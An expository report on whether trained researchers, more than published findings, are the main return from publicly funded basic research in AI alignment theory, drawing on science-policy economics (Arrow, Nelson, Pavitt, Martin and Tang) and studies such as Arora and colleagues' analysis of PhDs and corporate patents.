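# Trained researchers as the main output of publicly funded basic research in AI alignment

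## Alignment theory, its funders, and what counts as an output

Basic research is done to understand something, without a specific application in view. Governments fund much of it, and economists have argued since the late 1950s about what the public gets in return. The obvious return is findings, in the form of papers, proofs and data. Science-policy scholars at the University of Sussex, including Keith Pavitt, Ammon Salter and Ben Martin, argued that much of the benefit also comes through the skilled people whom the research trains. *The economic benefits of publicly funded basic research* (Salter and Martin, 2001) reviewed the statistical studies, surveys and case studies of these benefits for science as a whole. The same question now arises for theoretical AI alignment, a much smaller and younger field whose findings have few immediate uses.

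Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their designers or users intend. It is hard partly because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. They take a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, and change those values in small steps until the network does well on a set of examples. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that infinitely many functions fit the same examples but give different outputs in other cases. A network can therefore do well in training and act unsafely once conditions change.

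Much alignment research involves testing and correcting particular models. The term "alignment theory" covers agent foundations and interpretability theory. Agent foundations is more abstract mathematical and conceptual work on what goals, reasoning and agency are, and researchers intend it to apply to any sufficiently capable AI system. Interpretability theory is the search for principles for describing and understanding a neural network's internal computation, as distinct from building a tool to inspect one model.

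### A problem from each field

The usual mathematical picture of a rational agent puts the agent outside its world, much as a chess player sits outside the board and can hold the whole position in mind. Real agents are part of the world they act on, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveyed the problems this causes. Such an agent's model of the world has to fit inside that world, and the agent has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts might be modified.

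AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a learning agent, illustrates the problem. It considers every environment in a very broad class (the "lower semicomputable" ones, roughly those that a computer program can approximate step by step) and is the optimal agent for that class. But AIXI is itself too complex to belong to the class, so a world that contains a second AIXI does not belong to it either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the first agent then cannot consider the true environment, and every guarantee that assumed it could no longer holds. A related result in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) is that the number of an embedded agent's internal states limits what it can remember and compute. Agent foundations lacks a definition of good reasoning that an agent in this position could meet.

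For interpretability theory, take the question of how structure forms inside a network during training. Classical statistics describes an ideal learner that starts with beliefs about which parameters are right and updates them as data come in. With enough data, the beliefs gather into a bell curve around the best setting. The theorem needs a condition, roughly that any small change of the parameters changes what the model does, and neural networks break it. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, covers the models that break the condition. Its central formula gives each region of parameter space a score, the free energy F:

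F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the average error of the best solution in the region, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how complex that solution is. The learner's belief concentrates where F is lowest. Consequently, when two solutions have equal error, the learner puts more belief in the one with the smaller λ (*Patterning*, 2026).

When the errors differ, the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose a crude solution has L = 0.5 and λ = 10, and a refined one has L = 0.4 and λ = 30 (the figures are invented). At 1,000 examples the crude solution scores about 569 and the refined one about 607, so the crude one is preferred because its score is lower. At 2,000 examples the scores are about 1,076 and 1,028, and the refined one is preferred. The switch happens fairly abruptly, near 1,460 examples, which is why the theory predicts that learning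 happens in stages.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended this from prediction to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and reward. They trained a small agent to find a piece of cheese on a grid. In about a third of the episodes the cheese lay in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could lie anywhere. The agent first learned to drift up and to the left, then to head firmly for the top-left region, taking the cheese if it could on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each change its regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, fell sharply while the estimate of λ rose. The experiment illustrates the alignment problem on a small scale, because anyone who had tested the agent only with cheese in the corner would have had trouble telling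 the last two stages apart.

The proof in that paper concerns the ideal learner. Developers train real networks by stochastic gradient descent, and the link between the two is a conjecture with experimental support. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the working method, which is to treat training as if it were the ideal process, derive a prediction, and test it on a real network. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) cites six empirical papers as evidence that this is a useful way to look at networks. A gridworld is still much simpler than a commercial language model.

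### Why there is so little to sell

Work in agent foundations is deliberately removed from application. Alex Altair, who works in the field, writes in *Agent foundations* that he spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to formulate and prove theorems, and that he plans no experiments. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and in his view present-day models do not show the phenomenon. He compares his approach to that of Alan Turing, who worked out what computation is without running experiments on computers.

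A long reader's comment under Altair's essay disputes nearly all of this. The commenter argues that people and current AI models are both somewhat like agents, so theories can be tested on them, and that a theory with no bearing on either will probably not fit the first dangerous systems. The commenter adds that most mathematics never finds a practical use, and that the exceptions mislead people because they are so well remembered. Another reader answers that Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's thought experiments all began as reasoning from first principles, and that most experiments also lead nowhere. The critic has the stronger point about testing, since the physical theories on that list became established when experiments confirmed them. The dispute is over whether the findings will ever be useful, and nobody in it expects them to be useful soon.

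If the critic is right that the theorems may never apply to anything, the trained researchers look like the safer thing for a funder to pay for. But researchers who have spent years on an untested theory may have learned less that is useful elsewhere.

Singular learning theory is closer to practical use because it provides a number, the local learning coefficient, that researchers can estimate while a network trains. AISI lists this coefficient among the quantities worth tracking. It hopes that a good theory of training would let developers predict harmful tendencies and intervene before the harm and expense occur, but acknowledges that no concise, predictive theory exists yet.

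Alignment theory is basic research, but the people who do it care a great deal about its use. The economist Richard Nelson once assumed that basic scientists did not. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) recalls that his own study of the transistor's origins changed his mind, because much of what is called basic research starts from a practical puzzle. Alignment theory belongs to what Donald Stokes called "Pasteur's Quadrant", his term for fields that seek deep understanding for the sake of a practical problem. The field has a purpose, although a single theorem usually has no application that anyone could name in advance.

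### The economic case for public money

The standard case for publicly funding basic research comes from Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) and a paper Kenneth Arrow published three years later. Albuquerque (2008) summarizes Nelson's argument in *Apresentação*, an introduction to a Brazilian reprint of the paper. A firm may see strong demand for an invention and still be right not to pursue it, because in the present state of science the expected cost exceeds the expected revenue. More basic knowledge might lower that cost. But the results of basic research are unpredictable, and much of the benefit goes to people other than the one who paid for it, so private firms alone would fund too little of it.

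*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow 1962) argues more generally that research produces information, which is hard to sell. The first buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and compete with the seller. A careful buyer cannot tell what it is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Patents only partly solve this. Arrow gives the example of a metal found to resist high heat. Rewarding the discoverer fully would require a fee from everyone who later used the metal for that property, and from any inventor whom the result prompted to examine related metals. No workable patent law could track all of these uses. Risk adds to the problem, since nobody can be sure what a project will find, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed.

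Basic research does worst under these conditions because its results are used mainly in further research. A firm can profit from these results only by withholding them from others, which slows research for everyone. Arrow concluded that the money would have to come from "the government or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria". The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a report on US support for computing research, reaffirmed the general presumption that society invests too little in scientific knowledge without government support. According to *R&D grants and R&D tax credits to foreign-owned subsidiaries*, Arrow's version of the argument has come to dominate the thinking of most policymakers and funding agencies concerned with research in firms.

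The argument fits alignment theory well. Once a proof about embedded agents is online, every AI developer can use it for free, including competitors of whoever funded it. The San Francisco Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, finds the disincentive to private funding especially strong in "big science", which uses equipment such as lasers and particle accelerators. But a theorist who works as Altair does needs no such equipment, so a grant pays for little except the theorist's time.

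### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in people

In Arrow's account, copying ruins the market, and people can easily copy only what someone has already put into words or symbols. *Science, Technology and Innovation as Social Goods for Development*, following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, describes this codified knowledge as knowledge that one can express and share in formal language, such as a printed bread recipe. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and carry with them, such as a baker's feel for when to stop kneading. In research, a published proof is codified, while the judgement about which conjecture deserves a month's work is largely tacit.

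Economists call a person's acquired skills human capital. These skills are general if many employers can use them, like a lorry driver's ability to handle a lorry, and specific if only one can, like the driver's knowledge of one depot's layout.

Arrow's paper never treats trained researchers as what research funding buys. It treats the inventor's talent as an input to research, and employees who change firms as a way for information to spread. It describes the tie between teaching and research in universities as, for the economy, "something of a lucky accident". Martin and Tang (2007), in *The benefits from publicly funded research*, say the central assumption of the market-failure case is that research yields codified knowledge. Citing Pavitt among others, they reply that the tacit knowledge of trained people is equally important. They count the supply of such people as one of seven channels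 through which research benefits people outside the project.

If they are right, part of the case for public money needs a different argument. A skill can't be freely copied, so an employer who wants it has to hire someone who has it and pay them a wage. Arrow's reason for expecting too little research therefore doesn't automatically apply to training. There may be other reasons to expect too little training. For instance, a firm that pays to teach general skills can lose the trainee to a rival, and salaries may not reflect what a safer AI system is worth to the public. But someone has to make that argument separately, and for alignment theory in particular.

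### Who pays

In 2026 governments, philanthropic funders and companies all pay for alignment theory. AISI, a government body, runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project, and its call for proposals, *Our priority research areas*, covers questions ranging from highly theoretical to empirical. Philanthropic grant-makers such as Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025) fund nonprofit institutes and individual researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski and Garrabrant wrote their survey, and Timaeus, where most of the gridworld experiment's researchers are based, are both nonprofits. Companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ their own interpretability researchers.

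In this report, public funding includes philanthropy. Arrow's test was whether a funder is guided by profit and loss, and he named private philanthropy alongside government as a possible funder of research institutes. Public funding does not include company money, because a company can hope to recover some of its spending through its own products and staff.

Governments and philanthropists differ in what they count as a return. When a former alignment theorist goes to work for a bank, a finance ministry gains because the economy has one more skilled mathematician, but a donor who gave money to make AI safer gains nothing. The Sussex scholars wrote about benefits to the economy and society as a whole, so their evidence applies more directly to the ministry than to the donor.

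### Three different claims about people

"People are the main output" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The claim that trained researchers are the main output can mean that most of the good a grant does comes through the later work of the people it trained, rather than through other people's use of its papers. Martin and Tang make a weaker claim when they call tacit knowledge "equally important". Measuring these shares requires estimating what would have happened without the grant. If a gifted mathematician would have learned the same skills in another post, those skills don't count as a benefit of the grant.

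Calling trained researchers the main output can also mean that findings become useful only when someone who understands them carries them to where they are needed. For example, engineers at an AI company might want to estimate the local learning coefficient of their own model. If they can do it from the published papers and code, the published work was enough. If they fail until they hire someone who has done it before, the finding reached them through that person. In the second case, it makes no sense to ask how much the paper and the person each contributed, because neither would have achieved anything without the other.

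Finally, the claim can mean that training people is enough to justify funding the research, even if nobody ever uses the findings. This is the most demanding reading, because a funder must then compare the grant with direct training, such as the fellowships, courses and mentoring that the same money could buy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a research grant yields 7 units of benefit through people and 3 through papers, while the same sum spent on direct training yields 9. People account for most of the grant's value, but the grant beats direct training only because of its papers. If the grant instead yields 10 units through people and 12 through papers, papers account for most of its value, but the training alone would justify it because 10 is still more than the 9 from direct training.

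## The argument that people matter more than papers

Keith Pavitt, professor of science and technology policy at Sussex, thought that economists were defending public money for basic research with the wrong product in mind. Nelson and Arrow had treated the product as information. Pavitt thought it was mainly skill. Pavitt (1991), in *What makes basic research economically useful?*, complained of too much attention to the few scientific fields whose findings feed directly into technology, and too little to the many whose skills contribute to most technologies. He developed the argument in *National policies for technical change* (1996) and in *Knowledge about knowledge since Nelson & Winter* (2002). It has four premises and a conclusion:

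1. Using a research finding takes skill.
2. Most of that skill is tacit, so people cannot get it from reading alone.
3. People acquire it by doing research.
4. It spreads when they change jobs or deal with one another in person.
5. Public money for basic research therefore mainly buys trained problem-solvers.

Few people dispute that using a finding takes skill. A drug company without chemists would gain nothing from subscribing to chemistry journals. According to Martin and Tang, firms generally need to do some research of their own before they can identify and absorb useful findings from outside. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called this ability "absorptive capacity".

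Pavitt calls the skill tacit because of the kind of problem industry faces. Engineers who improve a complex system often have no theory that predicts how it will respond, so they change something, check whether the system got better, and try again. In the 1996 paper, Pavitt quotes an engineer who says this cycle is often the only method available. Written results can shorten the search, but the engineer still has to know what to try next.

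It is hard to establish how much of the skill is tacit. Klein (2016), in *Measuring Tacit Knowledge*, notes that empirical studies are rare, which is unsurprising for knowledge so personal and fleeting. He cites one exception, by David Chan, who compared pairs of trainee doctors with similar explicit knowledge but different amounts of experience. Pavitt had no such measurement for researchers. He inferred that knowledge is mainly tacit because the information view poorly explained some facts about countries and firms.

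If people learn by doing research, then funding research trains many new researchers only if students or junior staff take part. An institute of senior theorists with neither could publish excellent papers and train almost nobody. In an article for Times Higher Education, Pavitt argued that the most productive investments are in world-class research closely linked to postgraduate teaching. The premise also doesn't establish that the research must be basic. Engineers in a company's development laboratory go through the same cycle of trial and error, so basic research needs some further advantage as a training ground.

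Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. They show that findings are useless without skilled people, but skilled people may also need the findings. To show that the benefits come mainly from skilled people, and not just that such people are necessary, Pavitt needs their skills to be useful on problems far from the research in which they learned them. The training is then useful even when the findings are not. Pavitt claims this in his 1991 remark about skills that contribute to most technologies, and Martin and Tang support it by citing Christian Zellner's study of scientists who moved into industry.

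In his 1996 paper, Pavitt gives several reasons why the public should pay for basic research, including that nobody can foresee where its results will be used and that good research facilities attract international firms. He considers the most important reason to be that firms can lose the researchers they train. That reason is incomplete because trainees can pay for their own training by accepting low wages, as many doctoral students do. The case for subsidy also requires that trainees cannot afford to do this, or that the public gains more from their skills than they will ever earn.

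### The facts Pavitt wanted to explain

Pavitt pointed out in 2002 that many small countries in north-western Europe do relatively more basic research than the United States. If research produced information that anyone could copy, a small country would do best to let large countries pay for it and then read the results. South Korea and Taiwan also greatly increased their output of published papers as their economies developed. Firms publish too, although on the information view they should keep their results secret or patent them. About 9 per cent of American journal papers came from firms at the time of the 1996 paper, and some large European and Japanese companies in chemicals and electronics published between 200 and 500 papers a year, as many as a medium-sized university.

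On average, an American patent granted in 1994 cited 10.9 other patents, 0.9 journal articles and 0.7 other sources, so journal articles made up 7.2 per cent of the citations. University researchers wrote about 70 per cent of American journal papers, which puts universities' share of the citations at roughly 5 per cent. Academic research accounted for about 17 per cent of research and development spending, so judged by citations, universities supplied less than a third of the information one would expect from their share of spending. Drug patents cited journals often, while patents for aircraft, cars and non-electrical machinery rarely did.

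Pavitt argues in the 2002 paper that these anomalies "melt away" if knowledge is mainly tacit and carried by people. Language and the limited movement of people between countries keep much of the benefit at home, so a small country gains from doing its own research. It also needs its own researchers to use foreign results. Firms publish to show academics which problems they are working on, hoping for contact with people who know more than they have written down. The patent figures look low because patents cannot cite most of what firms get from universities. Some critics accused Japan of living off other countries' science. Pavitt replied that Japanese universities, with Japanese money, had trained nearly all the research staff in Japanese companies.

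Other explanations also fit the facts. A firm may publish to attract scientists who want a public reputation, or to stop a competitor from patenting the same idea. Patents are also a poor record of the research an invention draws on, because an inventor who learned a result from a textbook has no reason to cite the original paper. Codified knowledge can therefore contribute a great deal to an invention without appearing in the citations.

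Pavitt's own work suggests another explanation for why South Korea and Taiwan published more papers. He observed in 1996 that in Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, changes in relative performance in basic research had come after changes in technical performance. He took this to suggest that technical progress creates demand for basic research and the money to pay for it. If so, South Korea and Taiwan may have published more because they had become richer, whatever form the benefits of research took. The anomalies are evidence against the view that research yields only freely available information, but they are much weaker evidence about how the benefit divides between people and papers.

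### Seven channels and two ways of counting

Comparing people with papers requires a list of everything that research provides. Salter and Martin sorted the benefits into six categories. Martin and Tang's list of channels has a seventh, social knowledge, meaning research on how people and institutions respond to new technology. They illustrate the list with twelve case studies of British university research and label each case with the channels it used. The table shows how many cases have each label and which channels count as "people" under a narrow and a broad definition.

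| Channel | How the benefit arrives | Cases (of 12) | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful knowledge | Firms draw on findings and know-how | 6 | No | No |
| Skilled graduates and researchers | Employers hire them | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Instruments and methods | Industry adopts laboratory equipment and techniques | 7 | No | No |
| Networks | Firms get advice through researchers' contacts | 4 | No | Yes |
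| Problem-solving capacity | Firms get help with unfamiliar problems | 7 | No | Yes |
| New firms | Researchers and students start companies | 6 | No | In part |
| Social knowledge | Firms and governments learn how the public may react | 2 | No | No |

The narrow count includes only the graduates and researchers whom employers hire. The broad count adds the other channels that depend on people, including networks, problem-solving capacity and new firms. A network consists of people who know whom to ask. Martin and Tang attribute problem-solving capacity largely to the graduates whom researchers have trained. A new firm relies on its founders' skills, although it may also depend on a patent, which is codified knowledge.

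On the narrow count, people appear in six of the twelve cases, the same number as useful knowledge. On the broad count, they appear in all twelve, or eleven if the new firms are excluded. Martin and Tang picked the cases as illustrations, so these numbers don't show how common each channel is in general, but they do show how easily a change of definition can produce the result.

The same thing happens when benefits are measured in money. Suppose, using invented figures, that a research programme yields benefits worth 100: 25 from useful knowledge, 25 from graduates, 10 from instruments, 15 from networks, 15 from problem-solving and 10 from new firms. On the narrow count, which includes only graduates, people account for 25, the same as useful knowledge. The broad count adds networks, problem-solving and half the value of the new firms, which brings the total to 60. People are therefore the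 main output only on the broad count, although the programme's benefits are the same on both.

A defender of papers could also count their benefits broadly. Networks form partly because scientists in a specialty read the same journals. Pavitt thought that publications helped firms find the academics they wanted to meet. In the 1996 paper he adds, following Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, that open publication lets employers make better-informed choices about which researchers to recruit. The useful knowledge channel is also mixed, since Martin and Tang include tacit knowledge in it. Because the channels overlap, adding them up would count some benefits twice.

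Harvey Brooks, of Harvard's Kennedy School, divides the benefits differently. He names at least six contributions of science to technology, including the new skills people gain by doing research, new ideas for technologies, tools for engineering design, and laboratory methods that industry later adopts. Skills take up one heading on his list, while up to four of Martin and Tang's headings could be credited to people. The number of headings depends on how the writer divided the subject, and a single heading may account for most of the value.

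### Why the shares are so hard to measure

The benefits have many causes, so better accounting would not remove the difficulty. Martin and Tang call this the attribution problem. A cheaper product may depend on an innovation, but also on marketing and how well the company runs its factories. The innovation depends on technological development and customer feedback on earlier versions, and that development depends on research and years of trial and error.

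Uncertainty grows at every step. Suppose analysts can only estimate that research contributed 20 to 60 per cent of a technological development, the development 20 to 60 per cent of an innovation, and the innovation 20 to 60 per cent of an economic benefit (these figures are also invented). Research's share of the benefit is then between 0.8 and 21.6 per cent, a 27-fold range. Dividing that share between people and papers would add another uncertain step. Even this calculation understates the problem, because it assumes that each cause has a separate share, which is false when a paper and a person are useless without each other.

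Estimates of how much basic research contributes to medical advances vary widely. In a 1976 study described by Martin and Tang, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps examined the publications behind major advances in treating heart and circulatory disease, and classified 62 per cent of the key articles as basic research. Jonathan Grant and colleagues later judged this approach unreliable. They used citation methods to trace five major clinical advances backwards, and found that between 2 and 21 per cent of the underlying research was basic. What a doctor learned from a colleague in a laboratory is even harder to trace, because unlike a publication it usually leaves no record.

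An early evaluation will tend to favour people, because a graduate can start work for an employer within a few years of the grant, while a finding may not be used for decades. Studies that rely on what is easy to count have the opposite bias, because papers, patents and licences are easier to count than skills. Nobody knows which bias is larger, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

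### How strongly the Sussex scholars put it

Pavitt made the claim most forcefully to a general audience, in Times Higher Education. He wrote that all the evidence showed business practitioners saw expertise, rather than "discoveries" or "ideas", as the main useful output of basic research. By expertise he meant trained researchers together with better instruments and techniques, background knowledge and access to networks. His academic paper *National policies for technical change* is more cautious. Its abstract says that basic research is useful for its mainly tacit skills "rather than codified and applicable information", but presents this as one of several propositions that deserve serious consideration.

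*Talent not technology*, a report by Salter and colleagues (2000), recommended that publicly funded research should increasingly aim at developing students' skills. It also noted that many foreign students leave Britain after their studies and take the benefits of their training with them. Salter and Martin's review, published a year later, is more guarded. It found that the importance of each kind of benefit seems to vary with the scientific field, technology and industry, and concluded that no simple model was possible. Sussex's own catalogue entry for the review nevertheless credits it with persuading policymakers to see the benefit as "talent not technology".

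Martin and Tang report that many studies find recruiting skilled graduates to be the "most important mechanism" through which firms gain from basic research. Elsewhere they call tacit knowledge "equally important" with codified knowledge, and describe useful knowledge as one of the main channels. These statements are compatible, because the largest of seven channels can still account for much less than half of the total benefit. The ranking also covers only firms, and a government or a charity might rank the channels differently. Martin and Tang conclude that a "formal, rigorous comparison" of the channels is impossible. Their evidence supports calling trained people a major output, and for many firms the one they value most, but they don't claim that people account for most of the benefit.

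In 2002 Pavitt warned that the pendulum had perhaps "swung too far". He meant that others, after accepting that knowledge was tacit, had put too much emphasis on regional clusters such as Silicon Valley. He replied that Stanford University serves much more than Silicon Valley. He still believed that people carry most of the knowledge, but denied that they have to stay close together for it to spread.

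### Tacit, or not yet written down?

Pavitt's argument would be seriously weakened if tacit knowledge were mostly knowledge that nobody had bothered to write down. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) object that economists apply the word "tacit" too freely. Writing things down takes time, and a small group has little reason to do it while its members can ask one another. Outsiders then see knowledge passing only between people and conclude that it can't be passed on any other way, though the obstacle may be the cost of writing it down, which a funder can pay.

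Engineers who have to hire an expert to estimate the local learning coefficient, for example, may lack only the right settings for a sampling procedure. Once someone publishes documented code and a guide to common mistakes, a competent programmer can do much of the work alone. A funder who believed the knowledge was tacit would pay for apprenticeships when a good manual would be cheaper.

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, reply that this conflates knowing facts about the world (know-what) with having a skill (know-how). A book about proving theorems contains facts about how mathematicians work, but its reader still cannot prove much without practice. Johnson et al. add that most relevant knowledge is partly tacit and partly codified, and that writing it down is not always progress.

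*Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* describes a further difficulty that Paul Duguid raises. Suppose a writer tries to include instructions for using a document. Either the document must explain itself completely, or the reader needs another source, a "codebook", to understand it. The codebook is also a text that somebody has to interpret, so at some point the reader has to know how to do something without looking it up.

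The reply shows that practice is necessary, but a student can get practice from exercises with model answers, which cost far less than a research post. The objection therefore keeps some of its force. Writing knowledge down cannot replace training, but it can make training shorter and cheaper. In a young field, much of the working knowledge exists only in the heads of a few people, and hiring one of them may be the only way to get it. As textbooks and software appear, the advantage of people over papers shrinks. Alignment theory is young, so Pavitt's argument probably fits it better now than it will in twenty years.

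### A theorem and a judgement

A published theorem is a hard case for Pavitt because a paper can convey the result perfectly well. Anyone who knows logarithms can use the free energy formula without meeting Watanabe or anyone he taught. Understanding the proof takes much more mathematics, but mathematics students learn much of that from ordinary courses and textbooks. Using the theorem takes skill, as Pavitt says, but that skill is common and people can acquire it without doing research in the field.

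When an engineer has to decide whether a theorem about an ideal learner is a fair guide to a commercial model, the formula doesn't help. Someone who has seen such predictions succeed and fail on real networks can judge this much better.

One of Martin and Tang's cases shows a published method reaching a firm in this way. The mathematics department at Durham University runs a consultancy, and its staff used the statistical design of experiments to improve a manufacturer's production lines. Waste fell from 18 to 3 per cent and output rose by 30 per cent. Statisticians had published the basic methods decades earlier, so the manufacturer could have read about them, but it still needed somebody who could see how they applied to its machines. This is better evidence for the value of trained people than for the value of basic research, because although the consultants were active researchers, a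 well-trained statistician who had never done research might have achieved as much.

Judgement about which problem to attack fits Pavitt's argument better. Some of it is already written down. Demski and Garrabrant's survey sets out open problems about embedded agents, and AISI publishes the questions it would like researchers to work on. A newcomer anywhere can read these and begin. The lists don't cover whether an approach that has failed for three months deserves a fourth month, or whether a neat result has avoided the difficulty that made the problem worth studying. An experienced researcher can give reasons for such a decision, but someone else given the same reasons may weigh them badly. People seem to acquire this judgement by making decisions and seeing how they turn out, and they take it with them when they move.

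Learning judgement from research depends on finding out whether one's choices were good. A mathematician usually learns fairly soon whether a proof works, but may wait decades to learn whether the theorem was worth proving. In agent foundations, the wait could last until the powerful agents that the theory describes exist. Meanwhile, a student may pick up a supervisor's taste in problems without either of them knowing whether that taste is any good. Interpretability theorists get an answer sooner, because they can test a prediction on an existing network and see whether it fails. The premise that people learn judgement by doing research is therefore more likely to hold in interpretability theory than in agent foundations.

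## Evidence from other sciences on people and publications

Pavitt inferred that people were important from facts about countries and patents, but other theories can also explain those facts. Later studies tested the idea more directly. Some researchers asked industrial managers how public research had reached them, while others measured how firms reacted when universities produced more papers or more PhDs. Economists have also studied what happened to science when a government expelled scientists or a war cut researchers off from foreign journals. This evidence comes from established sciences and engineering, so it applies to alignment theory only by analogy.

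### What managers and professors report

In the 1980s a Yale University team asked American managers of industrial research and development (R&D) to rate how relevant different sciences, and university research in those sciences, were to their industry's technology. Klevorick, Levin, Nelson and Winter analysed the answers in 1995 and found that managers usually rated a science as more relevant than the university research in it. Industry evidently used a lot of chemistry and physics that had not come from recent academic work. Its engineers had presumably learned much of this as students, which fits Pavitt's view that graduates carry useful knowledge into firms. But a student can learn established chemistry from a good teacher who does no research, so the result supports spending on science education at least as much as spending on basic research.

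The Carnegie Mellon survey is harder to reconcile with Pavitt. In *Links and Impacts*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2002) asked managers of American industrial laboratories how important various sources of information about public research had been to a recent project. Publications and reports ranked first, followed by informal contacts, conferences and consulting, with recently hired graduates well below them. This contradicts the finding, which Martin and Tang attribute to many studies, that firms benefit from basic research mainly by recruiting.

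In *Putting Patents in Context*, Agrawal and Henderson (2002) asked engineering professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to estimate how much of the knowledge leaving their laboratories for industry went by each route. The professors gave the largest share to consulting, similar shares to each other for publications and the hiring of students, and a small share to patents. These are guesses by professors in two departments of one unusual university. They may underestimate the share from publications, because they know the firms that contact them but never meet most of the engineers who read their papers.

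How publications and graduates rank in a survey depends heavily on the question asked. Suppose a company chemist solves a problem with a method from a journal. If a survey asks how the method reached the laboratory, the manager will truthfully answer that it came from a publication. That answer leaves out the training the chemist needed to understand the article. The chemist also wouldn't count as a recently hired graduate if the company recruited them fifteen years ago. A survey that asked what the firm would miss most if the universities closed might well put graduates first.

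In the MIT estimates, people transfer more knowledge than publications do if consulting is counted along with hiring, but not if hiring is counted alone.

Martin and Tang note that surveys of this kind also focus mainly on large firms, and that the R&D managers who answer them may have incomplete knowledge or biased views. For example, the PACE survey, which Arundel and colleagues reported in 1995, went to the largest industrial firms in the European Union. A small firm without a research department may depend on public research in quite different ways.

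Some surveys measure only how much industry depends on academic research, not how that research reaches firms. In 1991 Edwin Mansfield, whose work Martin and Tang summarize, asked managers in American firms about their new products and processes. He concluded that about 10 per cent would have been impossible or significantly delayed without academic research from the previous 15 years. He estimated the rate of return on academic research at 28 per cent. Beise and Stahl later confirmed his results with a much larger sample of German firms. These numbers support public funding, but they don't separate the contribution of people from that of papers, since a manager who credits a university with a new drug may be thinking of an article, a former student or both.

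### Matching papers, PhDs and patents to firms

In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) try to separate the effects of people and publications in a statistical study of large American companies. They point out that the earlier surveys did not measure how much relevant science was available to each firm, and they build such measures for three university outputs: papers, people with PhDs, and patents.

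The sample contains 3,372 publicly traded companies headquartered in the United States, observed between 1986 and 2015. Each had reported R&D spending at least once and held at least one patent. The companies averaged 28 patents and 16 scientific papers a year, but a few very active firms pull these averages up. The median across all company-years was one patent and no papers.

To count the university papers relevant to a firm, the study sorts papers into 25 fields of natural science and weights each field by its share of the firm's own recent papers. For example, a firm with 80 per cent of its papers in chemistry and 20 per cent in physics would have 9,000 relevant papers from a year in which universities published 10,000 chemistry papers and 5,000 physics papers (invented figures). Older papers also count, but they lose 15 per cent of their weight each year. The measure for university patents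 works the same way, with categories of technology in place of fields of science.

Patents rarely cite dissertations, so PhDs need a different method. Arora and colleagues collected 771,023 American dissertations in the sciences and engineering and used a language-processing program to compare their abstracts with those of each firm's patents. For every patent, they took the 1,000 most similar dissertations. They then added up the dissertations matched to each firm, giving more weight to closer matches.

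For example, Arifur Rahman earned a PhD at MIT in December 2000 with a dissertation on the wiring inside computer chips. The program ranked it among the 1,000 dissertations closest to each of five patents that the chip company Lattice obtained that year. None of those patents cited it. Lattice hired Rahman in 2001, and he produced patents for the company and later for Intel, Altera and Xilinx.

Arora and colleagues use the case to show that the measure identifies people a firm might want to employ. But the dissertation also led to a 2001 article, which more than a hundred later patents cited, including patents belonging to IBM, Seagate and Texas Instruments. The research reached industry through the person Lattice hired and apparently also through the paper, at IBM for example, and it would be hard to say which did more good.

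### Using Congress to separate cause from correlation

A firm with more relevant PhDs around it may patent more for reasons that have nothing to do with the PhDs. When a technology such as the microchip becomes promising, more students study it and companies invest more in it at the same time. The study therefore needed something that changes the output of universities and affects firms only through that change.

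Arora and colleagues found a source of variation in research funding in the politics of the federal budget. Subcommittees of the US Congress review each government agency's spending. Agencies' research budgets tend to be larger when Democrats hold more seats on the subcommittee and smaller when the majority party dominates it, perhaps because a party with a narrow majority has to win votes by funding more of what other members want. The make-up of a subcommittee should have little to do with whether, say, chip technology is advancing quickly.

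The calculation for PhDs first predicts each agency's research budget from the make-up of its subcommittees. It then links those budgets to dissertations through the agencies that funded the student's supervisor, and the dissertations to firms by how closely their text resembles the firms' patents. If a political shift brings more money to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, a firm whose patents resemble dissertations from NIH-funded laboratories should gain more relevant PhDs than one that draws on laboratories funded by the Department of Energy. The estimate uses only the variation in relevant PhDs that the make-up of the subcommittees predicts. Similar calculations cover papers and university patents.

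With all three outputs in the equation, the result for company patents is:

ln(1 + company patents) = 0.021 ln(1 + papers) + 0.338 ln(1 + PhDs) − 0.256 ln(1 + university patents) + other terms

The other terms include the firm's accumulated R&D spending, direct federal awards to the firm, and constants for each firm and year. The coefficient for PhDs means that 10 per cent more relevant PhDs lead to about 3 per cent more company patents. The coefficient for papers is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

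Arora and colleagues report the size of each effect for an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely firms differ:

| What the company does | With more PhDs | With more university patents | With more papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents obtained | +53% | −51% | No clear effect |
| Scientific papers published | +22% | −33% | No clear effect |
| Eminent scientists employed | +9% | −8% | Small increase |
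| R&D spending | +33% | −38% (borderline) | No clear effect |

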